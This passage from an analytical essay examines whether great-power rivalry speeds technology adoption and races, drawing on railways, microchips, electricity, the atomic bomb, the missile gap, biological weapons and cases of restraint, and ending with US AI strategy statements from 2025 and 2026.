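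Milner and Solstad's results also suggest that states feel less pressure to adopt new technology when two powers dominate the world. Adoption grew about 1.8 percentage points a year more slowly during the Cold War, even after they allowed for the concentration of power. This need not contradict Snidal's finding that the pursuit of relative gains matters most between two rivals, because Snidal asked when rivals fail to cooperate, while Milner and Solstad averaged over every country in the world. Two superpowers might push each other hard while the allies they protect feel less need to keep up. A contest between the United States and China could likewise speed up AI development in both countries but do little to spread AI elsewhere.

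### Sweden's first railways

Milner and Solstad used Sweden's railways to show how a foreign threat can overcome resistance at home. By 1853 the Swedish parliament had been debating and rejecting state funding for railways for more than 25 years. The state had already lost money on projects such as the Göta Canal. Opponents warned that trains would spread cholera, and large landowners feared the political effects of industry. Private investors had not filled the gap. Count Adolph Eugene von Rosen obtained royal permission for private railway schemes in 1845 and 1847–48, but both failed.

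The Crimean War broke out in October 1853 and dominated the session of Sweden's parliament that began in late November. Parliament soon agreed to large public investments in railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications in a speech there. The government put a colonel, Nils Ericson, in charge of planning the main lines, and he took defence needs into account when he chose the routes. Politicians had known for years that trains could carry troops, but the war made defence more urgent. By the early 1870s the government was spending almost 15 percent of its revenue on building railways.

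Sweden's railways are a good example of rivalry speeding up a technology. Railways cut freight rates by more than half, so they would presumably have reached Sweden eventually. But private investors had tried and failed, and the state agreed to pay because of the war.

The case gives less support to the statistics. Between 1845 and 1853 the concentration index fell by only a third of a standard deviation. By Milner and Solstad's estimate, a change of that size would speed up adoption by less than half a percentage point a year, which can hardly explain the end of a 25-year deadlock. A war involving Russia, the neighboring great power, explains it better. But that is a threat to one country in particular, whereas Milner and Solstad's theory is about pressure on all countries at once.

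### Defence research and private research

Sweden was buying a technology that already existed. Research budgets can help show whether rivalry also leads to new technology, because defence ministries are among the largest funders of research. In 2016, the US government spent about 78 billion dollars on defence research and development, 57 percent of its total research and development spending.

Critics have long argued that government defence funding may replace what companies would have spent themselves. If specialised engineers are scarce, a defence project that hires them takes them away from other work. The funding could also lead companies to spend more, because a laboratory built for a government contract can serve a company's own projects too, making some of them profitable for the first time.

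Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, tested which effect is larger. They used data on 26 industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, over 23 years, and on individual French firms from 1980 to 2015. A simple comparison would mislead, because governments may choose to fund industries that are already growing. They therefore relied on changes in a country's total defence research budget caused by wars, elections and terrorist attacks, which have little to do with the state of any one industry.

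Suppose aerospace usually receives 30 percent of a country's defence research money and textiles receive 1 percent. If a war adds 10 billion dollars to that budget, the predicted increase is 3 billion dollars for aerospace and 100 million for textiles, whatever is happening in either industry. The economists checked whether private research grew more in industries with larger predicted increases.

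It did. In the 2020 revision of their paper, Moretti and colleagues found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6 percent increase in privately funded research in the same industry or firm. The first version put the increase at 4.3 percent, according to a summary by the Washington think tank ITIF (2019). In American aerospace, about 3 billion dollars of defence research in 2002 led to an estimated 1.9 billion dollars of additional private research, or 64 cents for every public dollar. Moretti and colleagues also estimated that private research in the United States as a whole was 85 billion dollars higher than it would have been without defence research. That estimate is less certain because it assumes that the pattern seen in ordinary budget changes would hold if the budget fell to zero.

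The effect on productivity was much smaller. American defence research grew by a third between 2001 and 2004, after the 11 September attacks. Moretti and colleagues estimated that the increase raised annual productivity growth by 0.005 percentage points. If that boost lasted a century, the economy would be only about half a percent more productive.

On average, public spending on defence research appears to increase private research spending rather than just displace it. This does not show that rivalry spurs innovation more than other public purposes do. Moretti and colleagues did not compare defence research with other kinds of public research, and they caution that there may be cheaper ways to encourage private innovation. Not every increase in their data was a response to a rival state, since the one after 2001 followed a terrorist attack.

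They also found that the benefits crossed borders. When the American government paid for more research in chemicals, private research in the German chemical industry rose as well. A state that cares about its lead gains less from its spending if that spending also helps foreign competitors. The foreign competitors in this study were in other OECD countries, most of them American allies, so we cannot tell from the results how much a hostile rival would gain.

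### The integrated circuit

The history of the integrated circuit, or microchip, shows in more detail how a state's demand for weapons can lead to a commercial industry. Engineers build chips from transistors, small electronic switches that Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented in late 1947. According to Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, AT&T had an ordinary business motive. It wanted something more reliable than the huge numbers of relays and repeaters that long-distance calls would otherwise need.

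Military funding also contributed to the research behind the transistor, however. Bell Labs built on wartime radar research, and the US Army funded its main competitor, a group at Purdue University. An army researcher estimated that the Purdue group was about six months from the same discovery. If he was right, the transistor would have arrived in the late 1940s even without AT&T's telephone business.

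The Korean War and the first Soviet atomic bomb then set off a rapid rise in American defence spending. By 1953 the Department of Defense was paying for trial production lines at five companies. In the late 1950s the federal government funded almost a quarter of the semiconductor industry's research. Most of that money went to established companies. New firms received only 22 percent of federal research contracts in 1959 but made 63 percent of the industry's sales. Mowery concludes that military purchases shaped the industry at least as much as military research grants did.

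The integrated circuit fits this pattern. In 1958 Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments worked out how to put many components on a single piece of material, where engineers had previously wired them together one by one. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor had the same idea and a practical way to manufacture the circuits. The military funded little of Kilby's work, but Texas Instruments wanted a product the military would buy. Mowery compares the prospect of large contracts to a prize for which the company was willing to risk its own money. The company wanted profit, which it expected to earn from a customer motivated by power.

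At first the chips cost too much for ordinary customers, but the US government bought them for two programmes. Apollo, which President Kennedy announced in May 1961, aimed to land astronauts on the Moon, and Minuteman was a nuclear missile that needed a guidance computer. Both were part of the rivalry with the Soviet Union, and neither had to make a profit. The following sales figures come from History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*, except for sales to other buyers, which are the difference between the first two columns.

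| Year | Total sales ($ million) | Sales to US government ($ million) | Sales to others ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

Mowery reproduces a different estimate of the government's share in 1965, 55 percent, so the exact timing of the change is uncertain. But the share clearly fell, and by 1978 it was 10 percent. Government purchases grew almost thirtyfold between 1962 and 1968, and the government's share fell only because other customers' purchases grew faster.

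Those customers came because chips had become cheaper. The economist John Tilton, whose figures Mowery uses, found that the cost of making early semiconductor devices fell by 20 to 30 percent each time the total number made doubled. At those rates, four doublings would reduce the cost to between about 24 and 41 percent of its original level.

Judging roughly from sales, the government paid for most of those doublings. Total sales since the start of 1962 rose from 4 million dollars at the end of that year to 61 million at the end of 1964, which is almost four doublings. The number of chips must have grown even faster, because prices were falling. The government bought 54 million dollars' worth of the 61 million. If Tilton's range held for integrated circuits, this growth in output brought the cost down to about a third of what it had been.

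A company could in principle have done the same by selling chips at a loss until they became cheap. Texas Instruments knew a commercial market might exist, and one of its first demonstration projects was a small computer built from the new circuits. But a company that sold at a loss would have borne the whole cost of the early doublings, while competitors could have learned from its methods and undercut it. Profit alone would probably have produced a chip industry eventually, and missiles and the Moon landing probably produced one sooner, though no one can say by how many years.

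Rivalry alone does not explain the American result, because other countries were in the Cold War too, and the Soviet Union had at least as much reason to fear its rival as the United States did. The US military bought from new firms that had never supplied it before, whereas Western European defence ministries gave most of their money to established suppliers. It also required each supplier to share its designs with a second manufacturer, so that a production problem at one firm would not delay a weapon. Knowledge therefore spread quickly through the industry. The US armed forces also deliberately passed technical information about computers to companies and universities, which the British and Soviet militaries did less.

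The early computer industry followed a similar path. The federal government paid for 59 percent of computer research at seven large American companies between 1949 and 1959. When IBM was deciding whether to put its model 650 into full production, it expected to sell 250 machines, 50 of them to the federal government. It eventually sold 1,800. By 1966, federal agencies had no more than a tenth of the computers installed in the country.

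The military lost much of its influence over the technology once commercial customers dominated. In the 1950s and 1960s, civilian industry benefited from technology that defence had paid for, which economists call a spillover. Mowery found that by the 1970s spillovers were running from civilian industry to defence. Companies were improving civilian chips quickly, while military procurement was slow. As a result, chips made to military specifications often performed worse than commercial ones, although they could withstand more heat and vibration.

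The Department of Defense tried to close this gap in 1980 with a programme for very high-speed integrated circuits. It planned to spend slightly more than 200 million dollars over six years, but the programme lasted ten years, cost nearly 900 million and missed its goals. By then the government was too small a customer to steer the industry.

In 1987 the American government began paying half the costs of Sematech, a research consortium of American chip makers that were losing ground to Japanese companies. Defence advisers argued that the armed forces depended on a healthy civilian chip industry, so defence money went into manufacturing methods for civilian products. Sematech's results are still disputed. American firms did recover in the early 1990s, but much of the recovery was due to the troubles of their Japanese competitors and the growth of Korean and Taiwanese chip makers, which bought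 American equipment.

A government that wants to lead in a technology therefore has the most influence while it is the main customer. Whether governments have such influence over AI depends on how much of it they pay for. The chip industry also shows that a technology can grow at first because governments seek power and later almost entirely because companies seek profit, so we can't infer why a technology first grew from who pays for it today.

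### Electricity and the slow arrival of military advantage

Chips eventually changed warfare, but a state that rushes to develop a technology usually hopes for a quick advantage. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) gives reasons to doubt that general-purpose technologies provide one. Allan Dafoe is the political scientist behind the theory of military-economic selection, and Jeffrey Ding studied with him at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI.

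Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue in "Engines of Power" that analysts treat AI too much like a single weapon. A narrow technology such as the submarine or the atomic bomb changes war through one or two uses, whereas electricity changed it through hundreds of small ones, including searchlights, telephones, gun controls and radio. Electricity also changed the factories that made the weapons. These effects took decades, because people had to invent complementary equipment, train electricians and reorganise both factories and fleets.

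Industry and navies have both been slow to make full use of some new technologies. Industrial dynamos, which generate electricity, appeared in the 1870s, but American factories did not see the full benefit until the 1920s. The British navy introduced electric firing of its guns in the early 1870s, but in 1914 only about half its battle fleet had a central system for firing them together. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers feared that orders from shore would weaken their authority at sea.

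People at the time also could not foresee which uses of electricity would give a military advantage. Newspapers and inventors predicted electric rays that would destroy whole armies. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who did as much as anyone to bring electricity into the fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". A state that had rushed to develop electrical weapons in 1890 would probably have funded the wrong ones.

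Ding and Dafoe then argue that the armed forces that benefited most were those with a strong civilian electrical industry behind them. Their main example is Russia. The Russian military trained scientists, paid for research and was the country's largest buyer of electrical goods. It had some early successes, such as the electric mines that damaged two British ships in the Crimean War. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and few trained electricians, and it imported critical parts. The Germans took 100,000 prisoners at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, where Russian forces were so short of signalling equipment and of people who could encrypt messages that the Germans could learn their marching orders.

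Russia was poorer than Britain overall, which alone might explain its weakness in electricity. To check this, Ding and Dafoe compared the two countries' submarines, which needed a much smaller group of specialists. Russia came far closer to Britain in this area. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the First World War, and its best classes matched foreign ones.

This comparison helps, but it covers only two countries, and submarines make an imperfect contrast because they ran on electric batteries and motors. Russia also depended on Germany for their engines. Still, the Russian case is a useful corrective to the history of the microchip, because the Russian military also tried to create an industry through its own demand and failed. American military demand worked as well as it did because the United States already had Bell Labs, strong universities and many electronics firms.

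If AI follows the same course, adopting it widely will matter more than developing it first. Suppose one country develops a technology a year before its rival but needs 40 years to spread it through its armed forces and industry, while the rival needs 30. If both spread it at a steady rate, the rival catches up four years after the first country starts, when each has completed a tenth of the work, and is ahead from then on. The head start would have brought very little benefit, and the money spent on gaining it might have done more good in training engineers. Ding and Dafoe similarly say that militaries will need a broad base of people skilled in AI more than they need star researchers.

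This weakens the case for sprinting, but it does not mean a country can safely ignore the technology. Ding and Dafoe argue that a country without the necessary industrial base may stay behind for decades, whereas other scholars had suggested that general-purpose technologies spread so easily that weaker militaries soon catch up. A government that accepts Ding and Dafoe's argument still has a reason to compete, but over education, industry and adoption. The argument also makes Milner and Solstad's results more relevant, because they measured adoption.

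Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI to the early 2010s and estimate that, if it follows electricity's timetable, its main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They present this as a rough guide from one historical case, and they note some evidence that newer general-purpose technologies raise productivity sooner than older ones did. AI's effects could also come sooner because electricity first needed new wiring, motors and factory buildings, while a new AI model can run on existing computers, although an army must still learn to rely on it.

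*Engines of Power* also shows that a technology can spread slowly overall and still decide particular battles early. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. Within thirty years, British radio intelligence was tracking German ships and reading German codes, and one historian judged it the most important single factor in the defeat of the German submarines. Electricity had yet to have most of its effect on armies, but Russia had already suffered heavy losses at Tannenberg because it was behind in radio. A government that fears a similar gap in an area such as AI-assisted hacking can accept nearly everything in the paper and still want to hurry in that one area.

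## Were past technology races what their participants believed, and did anyone decline to race?

Governments act on what they believe about a rival, and they may be wrong. In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argue that the United States hurried to build the atomic bomb, and later the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), because it feared its enemies were hurrying too, when they were not. If such mistakes are common, better information could remove some of the pressure to race. Governments have also given up technologies that a rival might go on developing, so rivalry does not always force them to race.

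### The German bomb

Albert Einstein, Leo Szilard and other physicists who had fled Europe urged the American government to start atomic research because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that the Germans might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the Americans would be ready. Compton had seen no intelligence about the German programme but assumed that German physicists knew as much as he did. He also wanted the government to speed up his own work.

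Compton was roughly right about what the Germans knew, but wrong about what they would do with it. That same month, Hitler decided against a crash programme. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and German industry needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The Germans also thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed. The two governments had similar knowledge but made opposite decisions, partly because they expected different things of each other.

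Acting on the American guess was still reasonable. In the earlier stag-hunt example, where being behind meant a loss of 9, a state was better off building if it thought the chance that its rival was building was more than one in six. If the loss were 103, a chance of just over 1 percent would be enough. A Nazi monopoly on the atomic bomb must have looked at least that bad. Belfield and Ruhl accept that the scientists were right to push for the project in 1942, given how little they knew.

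The evidence against a German bomb built up slowly. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he agreed a German bomb was unlikely but could not treat the matter as settled. In November 1944 an Allied mission searched German papers in Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, later called them "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. Goudsmit was less certain at the time, and full confirmation came only in the spring of 1945, but his team had reached Strasbourg eight months before the first American test.

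Hardly anyone left the Manhattan Project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Retrospective*, Holdren describes him as the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail to build a bomb. A reader of *Remembering Joseph Rotblat* points out that a few others, including Lise Meitner and Franco Rasetti, had refused to join.

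Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account* that the colleagues who stayed most often gave scientific curiosity as their reason, because they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. He was writing forty years later. Security officers at Los Alamos, the laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, had forbidden him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so his list comes from conversations before the ban and from much later ones.

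Some of the scientists may also have known less than Rotblat did. The chemist Glenn Seaborg recalled in IEER's *Always the Target* that, until Germany surrendered, he and his colleagues expected the bomb to be used against it.

Robert Wilson, who headed the research division at Los Alamos, held a meeting in early 1945 to ask why the laboratory was still building a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. About twenty people came. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, he recalls that the director, Robert Oppenheimer, advised him not to hold the meeting, then attended and dominated it. Oppenheimer pointed out that governments would soon meet in San Francisco to found the United Nations. The scientists agreed that a peace organised in ignorance of the bomb would be a bad one, and that the military might keep the weapon secret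 unless someone demonstrated it. They decided to carry on, though Wilson himself called this reasoning a "rationalization".

The Manhattan Project continued past this point, so fear of Germany cannot have been its only motive. The United States was still fighting Japan, which gave the bomb a military use even without a German competitor. Groves, who ran the project, may also have had another reason to race. Rotblat recalled him saying over dinner in March 1944, more than a year before Germany surrendered, that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

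It is harder to say what would have happened without the original fear. The project took 0.4 percent of American output in 1944, and a government at war might well have spent that on aircraft and ships instead. Belfield and Ruhl point out that neither Japan nor the Soviet Union had a serious programme during the war either, and that the Soviet Union built its bomb so quickly afterwards because it had stolen American secrets. So nuclear weapons would probably have come later, perhaps by several years.

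### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an ICBM, and in October it launched Sputnik. Many American officials came to fear that the Soviets would soon have enough missiles to destroy the American bomber force on the ground. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this fear, announcing in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs.

A CIA history, Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, compares the forecast that the American intelligence agencies approved in February 1960 with the numbers that later analysis established. The figures are for Soviet ICBM launchers:

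| Date | Actual number | Air Force forecast | Agencies' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Middle of 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| Middle of 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| Middle of 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

The US intelligence agencies' forecast of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. It was still lower than a 1958 estimate that the Soviet Union could have 500 by 1961 or 1962. A panel of experts had expected 30 to 40 Soviet test flights by the summer of 1959, but only 25 took place, so the agencies dropped the idea that the Soviet Union was running a crash programme.

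The analysts' main mistake was that they did not know the Soviet government had decided to deploy very few of its first ICBMs, which were powerful but cumbersome, and wait for a better model. Because the tests continued, they assumed that the missile would enter service in large numbers. They had little other evidence. As of February 1960, they had not identified any Soviet launch sites, and the CIA's analytical directorate had the equivalent of only ten to twelve people working full-time on the question.

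The forecast also depended on what the agencies were estimating. The defence secretary, Thomas Gates, said they had moved from estimating how many missiles the Soviet Union could build to estimating how many it intended to build. Several senators suspected a trick. The Air Force believed that Soviet leaders wanted decisive superiority, and its forecasts for 1962 and 1963 were the highest. Its own missile force stood to grow if the threat was large, so its officers, though not necessarily dishonest, had less reason than anyone to look for a smaller number.

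The missile gap scare suited the Democrats who hoped to win the presidency in 1960, and John F. Kennedy consistently misdescribed the trend, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the common excuse that nobody told Kennedy the truth until he took office. On a secret White House recording in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, calls the gap a myth that did great harm.

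Satellite photographs and other new intelligence settled the question in 1961. In June the agencies still estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers. A memorandum of 6 September, which the State Department has published, called that figure "probably too high" and reported that individual estimates ran from "a few" to 125. Later that month the agencies cut the figure to between 10 and 25, although the Air Force still estimated about 50 (State Department, *National Intelligence Estimate*, 1961). The agencies now expected 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, which was correct.

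The figure of exactly four Soviet ICBMs comes from later analysis, although Belfield and Ruhl, following the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, attribute it to the 1961 estimate. Their main point still holds, because the United States had about forty ICBMs at the time and so was ahead even if the Soviet Union had 25.

They also argue that the American build-up was unnecessary and that it hastened the arrival of weapons that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning. This is plausible for the years before 1961. But the United States did not slow down when it learned the truth. It went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, whose guidance computers helped create the microchip industry. If a false belief had been the only reason for the build-up, correcting it should have made more difference.

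Part of the explanation is that the Soviet threat was real, although smaller than American officials had feared when they wrongly believed the United States was behind. The September estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within reach of Western Europe. It also correctly predicted that the ICBM force would start to grow once the new model was ready.

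### Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation

A government can also be right that a rival is working on a technology but wrong about what the rival will achieve. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build what it called fifth-generation computers. These would run many processors at once and reason by formal logic, and their designers hoped people could talk to them in ordinary language. Some American computer scientists warned that Japan would do to the American computer industry what it had done to the car industry.

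The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, used Japan's Fifth Generation project to help persuade Congress to pay for its own programme, Strategic Computing, which ran from 1983 to 1993. It was supposed to produce machine intelligence for military use. DARPA chose three demonstrations: a vehicle that could drive itself across country, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The programme cost about 1 billion dollars, while the Japanese government spent roughly 400 million on its project.

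Neither project reached its main goal. The Japanese researchers built working prototypes, but ordinary commercial computers improved so fast that few customers wanted specialised ones, and in 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone. DARPA's vehicle could follow roads slowly but was no use on a battlefield. The programme paid for good research on computer vision and parallel computing, but in the early 1990s DARPA ended it and moved the money to more applied work, such as modelling nuclear explosions.

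Japan's ambition was therefore real, but the predicted threat never materialised. DARPA had its own military reasons for wanting intelligent machines, so the Fifth Generation probably affected the size and timing of the American programme more than whether there was one. Although the money came from the defence budget, the fear was largely commercial, so this is a less clear example of the power motive than the bomb or the missile.

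This kind of error may be especially easy to make with AI. Belfield and Ruhl cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that a country can fake advances in AI fairly easily, and that others might then spend heavily to match abilities that nobody has. Unlike a missile silo, a program's abilities don't show up in satellite photographs. People disagree today about how close China is to the United States in AI for some of the same reasons.

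### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. The United States had been developing them since the Second World War and had stocks ready for use. Nixon ordered the military to destroy the stocks and to limit its research to defence. He did this during the Cold War, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same.

Several things made the decision easier. Germs act slowly and depend on the weather, so commanders could not be sure whom they would infect or when. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons were also cheap compared with nuclear ones, and American research might have shown poorer countries how to make them. And the public disliked chemical and biological weapons, especially after nerve gas from an army test site apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968.

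In 1972 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing biological weapons but has no inspection system.

The Soviet Union then expanded its programme. From the early 1970s it built a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines, and it eventually employed tens of thousands of people on the largest biological weapons programme in history. They worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth, but they learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

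This is strong evidence against relying on restraint. The United States gave up a weapon, and its main rival, the Soviet Union, promised to do the same but cheated for about twenty years. The treaty may even have helped the cheating by making the West less watchful. An accident or a theft in the Soviet Union could still have started an epidemic anywhere. If the weapon had been one that decides wars, the side that kept its promise might have lost everything before it discovered the deception.

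But the Soviet leaders were also reacting to a secret American programme that did not exist. They thought the United States was ahead in genetics, and many of them assumed that the Americans were cheating as well. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was genuine, but without inspections he had no good way to prove it. The officials and scientists who ran the Soviet programme depended on it for their careers and budgets, so they had little reason to question the assumption. Inspections might not have stopped the programme, because the Soviet leaders might have refused to sign a treaty that included them.

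The American decision still held up. The United States did not need germ weapons to deter a germ attack, so the Soviet lead, though frightening, gave the Soviet government little it could use. In the terms of the earlier example, the United States lost far less than 9 by being behind.

### Airliners and nuclear programmes

The American supersonic airliner is a civilian example. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde together, and the Soviet Union was working on the Tupolev Tu-144. Kennedy announced an American competitor in 1963, and Boeing later won the contract to design it. No company would pay for such an aircraft alone, so the government agreed to cover most of the development cost. Supporters warned that the United States would lose its lead in aviation without the airliner.

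Congress cut off funding for the American supersonic airliner in March 1971, after a campaign against its expense and sonic booms. The United States kept its lead in commercial aviation, despite predictions that cancellation would end it. Airlines put only fourteen Concordes into service, and the Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year. Boeing did very well selling slower aircraft. Britain and France, which never recovered what they spent on development, are a good example of states building at a loss for national position. The United States refused to do so and was better off. But nobody's security was at stake, so we can learn little from this case about how a government behaves when it is afraid.

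Nuclear weapons are a much harder test of whether states will decline to race. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, writes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states have undertaken or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Sweden, a neutral country close to the Soviet Union, worked towards a bomb in the 1950s and gave up in the 1960s. A bomb would have taken money from its conventional forces, many members of the governing party objected, and Swedish officers had reason to expect American help in a war. South Korea dropped its programme in the 1970s under pressure from the United States, its protector. Argentina and Brazil, long suspicious of each other, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear sites.

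These countries show that states sometimes decline to pursue even the most powerful weapons, despite having rivals. But South Korea could rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection, and to some extent so could Sweden. No great power that believed its main rival had nuclear weapons has given up its own without another state to protect it.

### How selective the lists are

*Paths Untaken* contains many more cases. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. American engineers gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft. A Soviet committee cancelled an early computer network. Maas says elsewhere that his collection has about 160 candidate cases and that many need much more analysis.

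Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that states built and forget those that were only planned. He adds that people tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology would never have worked. Both points are fair, but his method has the opposite bias, because anyone who looks for abandoned technologies will find plenty. We can't tell from his 160 cases how often states show restraint unless we also know how many times they could have shown it and didn't.

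Many of the cases also have a simpler explanation. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol engines were more masculine, but the batteries of the time were heavy and gave cars little range. He also includes the end of Strategic Computing among his cases, although DARPA was moving money away from a disappointing programme and had not decided that machine intelligence was too dangerous to build. Maas acknowledges that states often stopped because a project looked unworkable or too expensive. He finds only "a few cases" in which concern about risks, treaties or public opinion seems to have been the real reason, and these matter most for AI.

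Belfield and Ruhl's examples are selective in a similar way. They chose two races in which the United States overestimated its rival, but it has also underestimated rivals. Some American officials expected the Soviet Union to need another decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in August 1949. Belfield and Ruhl concede that not every sprint is a mistake. Nobody has counted how often governments overestimate or underestimate their rivals, so two examples justify checking the evidence before racing, but not assuming that the rival is inactive.

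### What separated the cases

Doubts about a technology's usefulness seem to have been the main reason countries declined to race. German officials in 1942 thought an atomic bomb would come too late. US officials in 1969 thought germs were a poor weapon, and in 1971 Congress thought a supersonic airliner was a poor investment. In each case, the people deciding either didn't expect a rival to succeed or believed they could live with it if one did. This fits Jervis's view that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma. The clearest examples of restraint therefore come from cases where it meant giving up fairly little.

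Cost was a factor alongside these doubts, but it rarely decided the matter alone. The United States carried out the Manhattan Project and built ICBMs even though both were enormously expensive. Cost seems to have mattered mainly when the same money could buy something more useful, such as other weapons for Germany or conventional forces for Sweden.

Secrecy protects a project from domestic critics as well as foreign enemies, because people can oppose a project only if they know about it and are free to object. Critics of the airliner could lobby Congress. But at Los Alamos, security officers kept Rotblat from explaining himself, and in the Soviet Union hardly anyone outside the biological programme knew it existed.

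Verification has a more mixed record. Argentina and Brazil used inspections to reassure each other, and the lack of inspections badly weakened the Biological Weapons Convention. But the United States continued its missile build-up after getting better information about Soviet missiles, and continued the Manhattan Project after learning that Germany had failed to build a bomb. By then, both programmes had staff, money and new purposes. Information is probably most useful before a programme begins, when fewer people have a stake in it.

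Maas thinks AI lacks several features that made it easier for states to stop past projects. Many of the abandoned projects would have taken years to produce anything useful, had no profitable products along the way, and depended on a single institution that could cancel them. AI companies sell each new model as they go, and a company that stops can lose its customers to competitors. A state that no longer feared its rivals could have cancelled the atomic bomb in 1944, because nobody was making money from it. Withdrawing state support would not end AI development as easily, because companies would still have a profit motive to continue.

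## What do governments want from AI, and how much of it do they pay for?

If governments supply little of the money for AI, withdrawing it would do little to slow AI development. Governments describe what they hope to gain from AI in strategy documents and speeches, and their budgets show how much they are willing to spend to get it.

### American aims

President Donald Trump introduced his administration's main AI strategy, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), by calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Dominance is a relative goal, because it requires others to be behind. But in the same statement Trump also hoped that AI would create entirely new industries, which would make Americans richer whatever happened in China. The plan's introduction, which appears with experts' comments in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), combines the two goals by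 predicting that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits.

The administration also wants Americans to use AI widely. In the official summary of *America's AI Action Plan*, it argues that the country must have the most powerful systems, but that growth, jobs and scientific advances come from how people use them. It says the federal government's job is to create conditions in which private companies can innovate.

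In November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, a programme to train scientific AI models using the government's data and computers. The order (*Launching the Genesis Mission*, Federal Register, 2025) describes a "race for global technology dominance" and compares the effort needed with the Manhattan Project. Its research areas include manufacturing, biotechnology, nuclear energy and chips, so much of the work would be useful even without a rival.

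The Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of American output in 1944. Figures in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* imply a national output of about $33 trillion, so the same share today would be about $130 billion a year. Trump's order specifies no amount and repeatedly makes parts of the work depend on whatever money Congress provides.

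Trump made the bluntest case for rivalry in September 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had just published an essay asking companies to slow the rate at which their models improve. When reporters asked Trump the next day about slower development or stricter regulation, he said he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins", according to News' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) reports that he repeated the phrase on social media on 21 September and then rejected international control of AI in a speech at the United Nations.

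This is better evidence of a government's motives than Putin's similar remark to schoolchildren in 2017, because Trump was answering a question about policy. It also fits what other members of his administration had been telling the public. For example, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, predicts in National Herald's *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy* that the leading country in AI will be the leading military power. Neither man explained what winning would mean or how anyone would know the race was over.

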